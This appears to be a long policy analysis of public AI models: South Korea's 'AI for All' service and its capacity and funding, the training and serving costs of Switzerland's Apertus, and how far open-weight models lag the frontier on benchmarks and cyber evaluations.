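The companies sound less confident. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice-president, said at a press briefing in September that it might be hard for now to beat American companies' tools on performance alone, and that Kakao would focus on convenience. 안 (2026) transcribed the briefing in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토"*. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026) covers an October event where SK Telecom's Yoon Hyun-sang said that global companies were changing so fast that his own was following them. He planned to release the service quickly and improve it as customers responded.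 KT's Lee Hong-cheol conceded that foreign services were very good, but thought they did too little to help people act on the answers.

All three companies are therefore counting on the first premise being false. They expect people to use a somewhat weaker assistant if it is easier to reach and can get more done in Korea. But people can use two assistants, so they may order certificates through one of these and still take their other questions elsewhere.

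The best evidence of what the public expects is a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 on 30 September, commissioned by the newspaper Financial News. 윤 (2026), in *"챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데"… 인지도·품질 신뢰에 달렸다*, reports that only 10.4 per cent knew what AI for All was. Another 42.7 per cent had heard of it without knowing the details, and 46.9 per cent were hearing of it for the first time. They compared its likely quality with that of foreign AI as follows:

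| Expected quality | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Better than foreign AI | 14.6% |
| About the same | 40.2% |
| Worse | 37.4% |
| Hard to compare, or don't know | 7.8% |

Almost all users of generative AI can compare the national service with ChatGPT or Gemini from experience. Of the 877 respondents who had used generative AI in the previous three months, 85.4 per cent had used ChatGPT and 78 per cent Gemini. Only 7.2 per cent had used Kakao's Kanana and 6.7 per cent SK Telecom's A-dot, even though both companies already have very large numbers of customers. Being Korean and easy to find has evidently not been enough so far to make these services widely used.

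Low expectations could help the government, because people who expect a poor chatbot may be pleasantly surprised. The minister's promise, however, gives people a reason to be disappointed by one that is only fairly good. Most respondents knew little or nothing about the service, so their answers probably reflect their general view of Korean AI. The survey also left out people over 59, whom SK Telecom especially hopes to reach by telephone.

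The margin of error is only about 2 points because the pollster used an 80 per cent confidence level. At the usual 95 per cent it would be about 3 points, which is still far too small to change the results.

### How many people the chips can serve

A free service without usage limits could fail simply because too many people try it. Nam estimates how many daily users one company could serve with 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the number the government planned for each of two companies. The sum works like this:

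1. One chip produces about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The 256 chips together produce 2.56 million a second, or about 221 billion a day.
2. Demand varies, and the chips must cope with the busiest moment. If the peak is six times the daily average, the average can be only a sixth of full capacity, or about 36.9 billion tokens a day.
3. A person who asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each uses 2,000 tokens. Dividing 36.9 billion by 2,000 gives about 18.4 million daily users.

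That would be more than a third of the population, but the result depends heavily on the third step. If each user asked ten questions and got 1,000 tokens in reply to each, they would use 10,000 tokens per person, and the same chips could serve only about 3.7 million people. Models that reason before answering and agents that carry out tasks in several steps can easily use that much.

The speed in the first step may also be too optimistic. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). That is nearly ten times as many as Llama 3.3. A.X K2 will probably serve fewer people per chip, though it won't necessarily be ten times slower, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A company could send easy questions to a smaller model, but quality might suffer.

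The ministry's own planning figure is much more cautious. Gong said that about 2,000 B200s could support around 10 million daily users, as 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports. That is 5,000 people per chip, against 72,000 in Nam's estimate. With Nam's assumptions about speed and peak demand, the ministry's figure would allow each person 28,800 tokens a day:

| Tokens per user per day | Daily users on 256 chips | Daily users on 512 chips |
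|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.4 million | 36.9 million |
| 10,000 | 3.7 million | 7.4 million |
| 28,800 | 1.3 million | 2.6 million |

The government's plan for three companies was to give 256 of this year's 512 chips to the top-ranked group and 128 to each of the others. At the ministry's figure of 5,000 people per chip, a group with 128 chips could serve only 640,000 people a day. Each group wants 5 million monthly users. In the September survey, 40 per cent of recent AI users used it almost every day. If the same share of a group's 5 million users used AI for All that often, the group would have about 2 million users on a typical day. Most people will probably use it less, since they have other chatbots. The companies must also add their own investment.

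A shortage would also make the results harder to interpret, because people who wait a minute for an answer may go back to ChatGPT even if the answer is good.

### Why user numbers decide the money

The ministry made user numbers the main measure of success because people in the industry told it that a new service succeeds or fails within about a week. The ministry may also replace a company whose service has far fewer users than the others. When officials chose the three groups, they gave 50 of the 100 marks in the presentation round to access and plans for winning users, and 30 to quality, stability and security together.

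SK Telecom, Kakao and KT each aim for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, barely two weeks after the launch. SK Telecom hopes for 10 million in 2027. Someone who tries all three services counts three times, so if every group hits its 2026 target, AI for All could have anywhere from 5 million to 15 million different users.

For 2027 the government proposed a budget of 250 billion won:

- 170 billion won to rent about 2,000 B200 chips
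- 30 billion won in direct support, shared equally between the groups
- 50 billion won to develop more AI agents

Parliament passed the national budget on 2 December with many changes, so the final sum may differ. Officials expect to see by around March which services people use most, and they will probably divide the money for chips accordingly. This would send chips where people need them, but it could also magnify a small early lead. A group that gains users would get more chips, letting it run larger models or answer faster, and its rivals would have fewer chips to help them win those users back.

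The policy comes close to making the second premise, that a public model needs wide use to justify its funding, an official rule. But the rule applies more to the companies than to the programme. If Kakao's service fails, the ministry can move its chips to SK Telecom without abandoning AI for All. The whole programme would be in doubt only if all three companies did poorly.

The government also has a claim to input legitimacy. The 250 billion won makes up more than 80 per cent of its participatory budget, a scheme that involves citizens in spending decisions, according to 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*. But being in that budget doesn't prove much public involvement, since nine in ten people surveyed that month didn't know what the service was.

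### Results that would test the first premise

A large audience in December would be little evidence of whether people leave a weaker model. KakaoTalk has 49 million users (박, 2026, *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*), so Kakao could reach its target if about one in ten of them tried the new service once. A small audience would be just as hard to interpret, because many people may not have heard of the service yet.

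The share of first-month users who come back in later months would be much more useful. Suppose Kakao attracts 5 million people in January and 2 million of them are still active in July. That 40 per cent retention would be only slightly worse than Similarweb's estimate for claude.ai, though headlines might report that the service had lost 60 per cent of its users. If only 500,000 remained, Koreans used ChatGPT as much as ever, and the service had been fast and reliable, the result would support the premise.

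Knowing who left would also help. If the premise is right, regular ChatGPT users should notice the gap more and leave sooner than people new to AI. If both groups leave at the same rate, the cause may be something else, such as missing features or a loss of curiosity. A survey could check this by asking the same people about both services every few months.

The kinds of questions people ask also matter. If millions of ChatGPT users also kept using AI for All to get recipes, advice and help with writing, that would be strong evidence against the premise, because they would be choosing the weaker assistant for the same work. If they came back only to order certificates, which ChatGPT can't do, the service could still justify its cost. Other governments would then have a reason to build useful public services, but they would learn very little about whether they need their own models.

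All three services can use several models, so they could run the same kind of randomised trial that Liip could run in Zurich, with far more users. The ministry could make such a trial a condition of receiving the chips it hands out in March.

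## What it costs to keep up

AI for All's funding mostly pays for running models. A public body that trains its own model must also pay for training, and pay again for each new version. The third premise of the argument against public models is that public bodies can't keep up with the frontier, and cost is the most obvious reason they might fail.

### Apertus and the largest training runs

The Apertus team has published detailed figures for its training, which commercial developers rarely do. The first Apertus technical report, from EPFL and its partners, estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications) and about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour).

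The team trained it on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS in Lugano, using up to 4,096 of its 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips at once. At the speed the team measured with 4,096 chips, processing the 15 trillion training tokens would take about 59 days if nothing went wrong. The team considers 90 days realistic, so about a third of the time would go on restarts, faults and other overheads.

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a more speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both models are from 2025. The figures available for 2026 are mostly guesses, such as one in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*.

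| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 74 |
| A 2026 frontier model (forum guess) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 193 |

Alps would need about seven years to match Grok 4's training compute, even if CSCS used every chip for the job and each ran as fast as in the Apertus run.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 didn't seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked the improved methods other labs used. So the ratio of 74 probably makes Apertus look further behind in capability than it was.

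But the gap in computing is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The GH200 chips in Alps have about the same peak speed as H100s, so Colossus 2 is equivalent to roughly 140 machines the size of Alps.

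### Public budgets and company spending

Public projects have much less money than they need to keep up. OpenEuroLLM announced a budget of €37.4 million when it started in February 2025, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme. The project has also received the 10 million GPU-hours that Tan and colleagues describe. If each hour yielded as much computation as an hour of the Apertus run, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a 45th of the compute used to train Grok 4. The consortium also has to divide the hours between several models.

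In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, to build open models for science. Nvidia added $77 million, so slightly more than half of the support for this public programme comes from a chip company.

The EU has a much bigger plan for computing. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, those companies would spend the equivalent of €30 billion in less than three weeks.

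Epoch also estimates, in *The finances of AI*, that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front. The gigafactory money would therefore buy roughly one such centre's worth of capacity, spread over seven sites. That is a lot of computing for research and industry, and far more than Alps provides. But a single frontier training run would need a large part of it in one place, and other users would also want time on the same machines.

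Most of the cloud companies' equipment will serve customers, so a single developer's spending is a better guide to what a frontier model costs than their total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also includes the cost of serving customers. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much as OpenEuroLLM's announced budget in less than half a day.

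### The price of staying a year behind

A public body could instead try to match the frontier of a year or two ago. Two trends affect what this would cost. Each year's frontier models cost more to train than the last, but any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach because researchers find better methods and chips improve.

Suppose that training a frontier model costs F today, that this cost multiplies by g every year, and that the cost of reaching a fixed capability divides by d every year. The cost of matching the frontier of L years ago then works out as follows:

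1. L years ago, training a frontier model cost F/g^L.
2. Since then, the cost of reaching that same capability has fallen by a factor of d^L.
3. Matching it today therefore costs F/(g^L × d^L), or **F/(gd)^L**.

Suppose F is $1 billion, g is 2.5 and d is 3, so that gd is 7.5. Matching the frontier of six months ago then costs about $365 million. Matching the frontier of a year ago costs $133 million, and matching that of two years ago costs $18 million, so most of the cost of a frontier model comes from building it early.

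A lagging public model looks quite affordable, but the government has to keep paying. If it spends $133 million this year, its model is one year behind the frontier. A year later, a frontier model costs $2.5 billion, and the same $133 million buys a model about 17 months behind.

In general, a public model with a fixed budget B lags the frontier by log(F/B)/log(gd) years. Because F grows by a factor of g each year, the lag grows by log(g)/log(gd) years annually, which in this example is 0.45 years, or about 5.5 months. The public model still improves by about 6.5 months of frontier progress each year, but anyone who compares it with the latest assistants will see it falling further behind.

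To stay exactly one year behind, the government would have to multiply its spending by g each year. In the example, it would pay $133 million, then $333 million, then $833 million, and few public budgets grow that fast for long.

### Current estimates

The inputs above are only illustrative, and the estimates behind them vary. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5. Its other figures are consistent with this: training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49, so cost should grow by a factor of about 3.4 (5 divided by 1.49).

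But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's own cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs only about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, a growth factor of about 2 a year. Poleg puts the cost of that run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so $1 billion may be too high for F. If F is $500 million, every cost in the example halves, but the lag under a fixed budget grows at the same speed.

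The value of d is much less certain. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 a year, so setting d at 3 assumes that better methods also halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that methods are improving much faster. Even with some influential models excluded from its data, the computing needed for a given capability fell by a median factor of 16 a year and an average factor of 44. Multiplying the median by the factor for better chips gives a d of about 24.

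These are the results with F still at $1 billion:

| g | d | Six months behind | One year behind | Two years behind | Yearly growth in lag on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | $365 million | $133 million | $18 million | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 3 | $408 million | $167 million | $28 million | 4.6 months |
| 3.5 | 3 | $309 million | $95 million | $9 million | 6.4 months |
| 3.5 | 24 | $109 million | $12 million | $0.14 million | 3.4 months |

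The last row implies that a government could reproduce the frontier of December 2024 for about $140,000, which is hard to believe. Test scores can become cheaper to reach for reasons that don't help someone training from scratch. For instance, small models can learn from the outputs of large ones.

Apertus offers a rough check on how fast methods are improving. Grok 4 came out two months before it and used 74 times as much compute. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed each year, Apertus was about 22 months behind Grok 4. The same calculation with Claude Opus 4 gives 16 months. An engineer at Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus was around two years behind, which is close to the 22-month estimate. If methods instead improved 16-fold a year, Apertus should have been only about a year behind Grok 4.

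One practitioner's impression is weak evidence, and Apertus may also have trailed because of its strict data rules. Still, the impression suggests that the upper rows of the table are closer to what a public team experiences. On those figures, a country or small coalition could afford a model one to two years behind the frontier, but would need a rapidly growing budget to stay there.

### What the formula leaves out

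F covers only the training run that produces the model. For the second version of Apertus, Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU-hours in the main training runs, but the project's allocation was 9 million. The 2 million figure excludes post-training (the later rounds that teach a model to follow instructions), evaluation, small-scale experiments and idle time. A budget based on the main runs alone would have been far too small, though the model may have used less than 4.5 times their GPU-hours, because some of the allocation may have gone unused or to related work.

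Commercial laboratories also spend heavily on experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, said a developer wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a large training run. A public team that can afford only one such run and a few experiments has to guess more, and it may have no money left to try again if it guesses wrong.

Salaries are another major cost. Fattorini and colleagues found that staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the total. Cheap electricity would therefore save a public laboratory little. The laboratory might save more on staff if researchers accepted lower pay to work on an open model, though Lockwood doubts that enough would.

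Faults also waste computing time. The Apertus team expected something to fail every few hours during the first training campaign, so it saved its progress every 250 steps. An error in Nvidia's driver software slowed some chips unpredictably, and a flaw in the Linux operating system crashed whole computers. In the second campaign, start-up time, saving and stalls before failures made the larger model's training roughly 30 per cent slower than its measured speed implied.

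Some of the trouble came from sharing a scientific machine. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, note that commercial AI clusters do one kind of work, whereas Alps also runs things like weather forecasts. Preparing the text for the first Apertus put so much load on the storage system that other researchers temporarily had less access to it. During the second campaign, when another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends.

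Even free data takes work to collect. The second version needed pictures from a huge number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The repeated requests led internet providers to block an address that CSCS shares with its other users. The team had to stop downloading and work with the centre's security staff to build a filter.

Lockwood's warning about the resilience of public supercomputers was therefore partly right, but the Apertus team did finish its runs. Much of this work also doesn't need to be repeated. When two similar communication problems appeared in the second campaign, the engineers solved them faster because of what they had learned in the first. A government that funds one model and then disbands the team loses that benefit.

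Owning a machine also costs more than using it for one training run. Cost estimates usually spread the price of a chip over its working life and charge a training run only for the time it uses. A 90-day run takes up about 6 per cent of the life of a chip that lasts four years, but someone still has to pay for the other 94 per cent. A country that already has a suitable supercomputer can largely ignore this, but one that has to buy the chips for a single model could pay about 16 times the estimate unless it finds other uses for them.

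The formula assumes that public bodies train each model from scratch, but they can use less compute by continuing from an earlier model. Xu and colleagues continued from the first Apertus models, and their main runs used about a third as many GPU-hours as the original 70-billion-parameter model had needed.

### The falling price of an answer

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), published by Epoch in September 2026, found a much faster decline. The cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If d were that high and g were 2.5, a government could train a model two years behind the frontier for less than $1 million.

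Roodman measured the cost of running already-trained models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The comparison excludes what OpenAI spent to develop Luna.

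How quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price falls five- to tenfold a year. It cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2 on another. It also finds that running frontier models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive. A public service that does the same job every year should therefore get much cheaper to run, while one that keeps moving to the newest kind of model may not.

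The falling price of answers greatly helps governments that buy AI or adapt open-weight models, but it also makes it harder for a public model that lags behind to compete. If a company can offer last year's capability for a thirteenth of last year's price, it can give that capability away, and the public model loses any advantage it had from being free.

### When serving users costs more than training

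A popular model can easily use more computing to answer questions than it took to train. South Korea's planned 2,000 B200 chips, running all year, would supply 17.5 million chip-hours, almost three times what the main Apertus training run used. Each B200 is also more powerful than the chips in Alps, the supercomputer used to train Apertus.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and answering users takes about two. Answering users has therefore taken as much computing as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the first Apertus, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 45 trillion.

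A service with 10 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that point in about 15 months, while one with 100,000 such users would take more than a century. The tokens include everything the model reads, such as the city documents that Liip supplies with each question. In practice, serving becomes the larger cost somewhat sooner, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training.

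For a successful public chatbot, then, serving users soon becomes the main expense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. That is true if people keep asking for the same things, but they may ask for more as models improve, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Epoch AI reports an informal estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If so, chips could stay scarce and expensive even as each answer takes less computing.

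Small services pay more per answer because fewer people share the cost of running the model. The weights of Apertus 70B take up about 132 gigabytes, more than one H100 chip can hold, so serving even a single user takes several chips. To generate a token, the chips have to read all those weights from memory. They can read the weights once and produce the next token for 50 people at the same time, but they do nearly as much reading to produce one token for one person.

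Suppose a city rents four chips at $2 an hour each and keeps them on all day. It pays $192 whether or not anybody asks a question:

| Answers per day | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.92 |
| 1,000 | 19 cents |
| 10,000 | 1.9 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.19 cents |

A company with customers around the world can keep its chips busy at all hours, but a national service may be crowded in the afternoon and almost idle at night. If users leave for more capable models, the cost of each remaining answer rises, which makes the service harder to justify in the next budget.

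Public bodies can reduce this cost by sharing chips. CSCS now runs Apertus 1.5 for its own users and, through them, the Swiss academic community, so each university doesn't need its own machine that sits partly idle. The Apertus team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models that need less hardware. However, small models often give worse answers, as the Lisbon researchers found.

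A city can also pay a hosting company per token instead of renting chips. The host then needs enough other customers for the same model. This may partly explain why Apertus's tokens cost Liip so much more than Luna's, though Luna may simply need less computing per token.

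## How fast open models catch up, and whether public bodies can use them

A public body can offer a capable model without training one from scratch. Companies regularly release open-weight models that are far closer to the frontier than Apertus is, and anyone can download and adapt them. Most of the best ones come from China. A government that relies on open-weight models needs to know whether companies will keep releasing them and how far they trail closed models, whose makers keep the weights private.

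### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, which it calls the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 in the version that OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To measure how far open-weight models trail, Epoch goes through a period day by day:

1. It takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
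2. It finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that one.
3. It counts the days since then.

The lag is averaged over all the days. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.5. Judged by scores alone, open-weight models were therefore about five months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, almost 8 points above Kimi K2.6.

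Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index from random samples of the results and treats the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Under this generous rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright.

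In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. But that average covered the period since January 2023, so the difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Frontier models have also been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the record on the index rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, and by almost 15 more by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. A six-month lag equals about 7 points at the earlier pace and about 13 at the later one.

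### Why other estimates are longer

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag twice as long as Epoch's. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied only two. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
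|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Developers can tune a model towards public tests, or train on the questions by accident. The two public tests in the table are also so easy for current models that they leave little room for a gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own chips and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the weaker results on other tests. A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

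CAISI combines its test results by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, as in exam scoring. The chance that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

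The lag also depends on the skill. Government testers have looked most closely at hacking, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

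If open models take longer to catch up on long tasks, a public body could use one to answer citizens' questions sooner than it could use one to build an agent that handles a whole application.

The best models have since become better at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, completed 17 of those 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based the estimate in its title on GLM-5.3. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October model, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulations.

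Other estimates fall within the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project, uses a different composite index and finds a lag of only 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

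| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, from 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, January to May | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a composite index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
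| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) interprets CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing. The trend also depends on the starting date. On yaroslavvb's measure, the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, so any comparison that starts there will show open models catching up.

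Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model appears, then grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. CAISI and UK AISI base their lag figures on the open model's release date, so an agency that takes four months to adapt and test the model would have to add four months to those figures.

Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger than its estimate because leading companies don't always release their best models. For instance, when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, the model was more capable than any that ordinary users could try. But users can't leave a public chatbot for a model they can't access, so unreleased models matter to a public service mainly as a sign that the models available to users may soon get much better.

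### Why Apertus started two years behind

Three gaps separate a model like Apertus from the frontier: closed models lead open-weight ones, open-weight models lead fully open ones, and fully open models may lead those that public bodies build.

Artificialy engineer Federico Magnolfi estimated that Apertus 1.0 launched around two years behind the best American models, a gap he told Swissinfo is "enormous" in this field. At the time, in September 2025, open-weight models were about three months behind on Epoch's index. If both figures are right, the best open-weight models were about 21 months ahead of Apertus. Even if they were actually ten months behind, they were still more than a year ahead of Apertus.

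Epoch's estimates of training compute help explain where the time went:

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Computing power is a plausible cause of the first gap. American companies have far more of it than Chinese ones, so they can try more ideas and reach each new level first. But a follower can catch up with much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 six months later, with about an 86th of the estimated training compute. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), finds it surprising that American companies can't pull further ahead with such a lead in resources.

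Chinese developers may also learn directly from American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI jointly with another congressional committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. The chairmen of both committees are campaigning against Chinese models, which they compare to Huawei's network equipment. But if the allegation is true, Chinese developers are catching up partly through a method that a public body couldn't defend.

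Apertus 1.0 used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, more than any of the three open-weight models in the table, so a lack of training compute doesn't explain the second gap. The design of the models matters a good deal. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, whereas Apertus uses all 70 billion. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Qwen's compute was enough to train on about 36 trillion tokens, while Apertus trained on 15 trillion.

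The Apertus team also excluded data that other developers use. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that this can cause a "slight" gap in quality, so he evidently doesn't think it accounts for most of the two years. The later rounds of training probably matter more. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to such training, since both use the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company reports a 50 per cent gain on its own programming test after two months. Programming is also one of Apertus's weakest areas, along with mathematics, reasoning and tasks with several steps.

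Compute still limits this later training, because a team needs it for experiments as well as for the main run. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and its community lead acknowledges that people dispute how much it should get.

The gap between fully open and publicly built models is the least certain of the three. The comparison rests mainly on Apertus and OLMo, and the distinction between them is unclear because OLMo's developer also receives public money. Both models are fully open, so each team can adopt what works for the other. Public ownership may still slow a project down, as when the Apertus team had to give up its supercomputer during the day. But most of Apertus's delay seems to come from how its makers trained it, which a public body can change.

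### Building on someone else's weights

A public body can avoid most of the second gap by starting from an open-weight model. It downloads the weights, trains the model further on text in its own language or field, and then trains it on examples of good answers. After testing the result, it can run the model on machines it controls.

This saves most of the cost of training. An agency that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on another 150 billion tokens would need about 1 per cent of the main training compute of Apertus 1.0, or some 60,000 GPU-hours. The Apertus team's 4,096 chips could supply that in less than a day. Experiments and failed attempts could multiply the total several times, but it would still be far cheaper than starting from nothing. The agency would also have to check that the model hadn't lost other skills, as Apertus lost some of its skill in Swahili and Tamil.

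An agency that adapts open weights can also keep its lag from growing every year, which it couldn't do by training from scratch on a fixed budget. If the best open model is six months behind the frontier and adapting it takes four months, the agency's service starts ten months behind. The lag then grows until the agency adapts a newer open model, which brings it back to about ten months. SEA-LION already changes its base models this way.

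The best open models are often large, however. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, ten times as many as the larger Apertus, so an agency would need many more chips to hold it. Whether an open model saves money depends on which commercial model it would replace. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap commercial model of similar ability. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, which a small agency with half-idle chips would struggle to match.

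The agency mainly loses knowledge of how the model was made. It can publish the data it added, but it can't tell a newspaper whether the original developer trained the model on the paper's articles, or tell a citizen whether the model has learned from their medical history. It also inherits the developer's choices about which sources to use and how to answer political questions. Further training can change some of these answers, but nobody can easily confirm that it has changed all of them. The House committee points out that people can adapt and rename a model without disclosing where it came from. A public body could at least avoid this by naming the base model and publishing its own tests.

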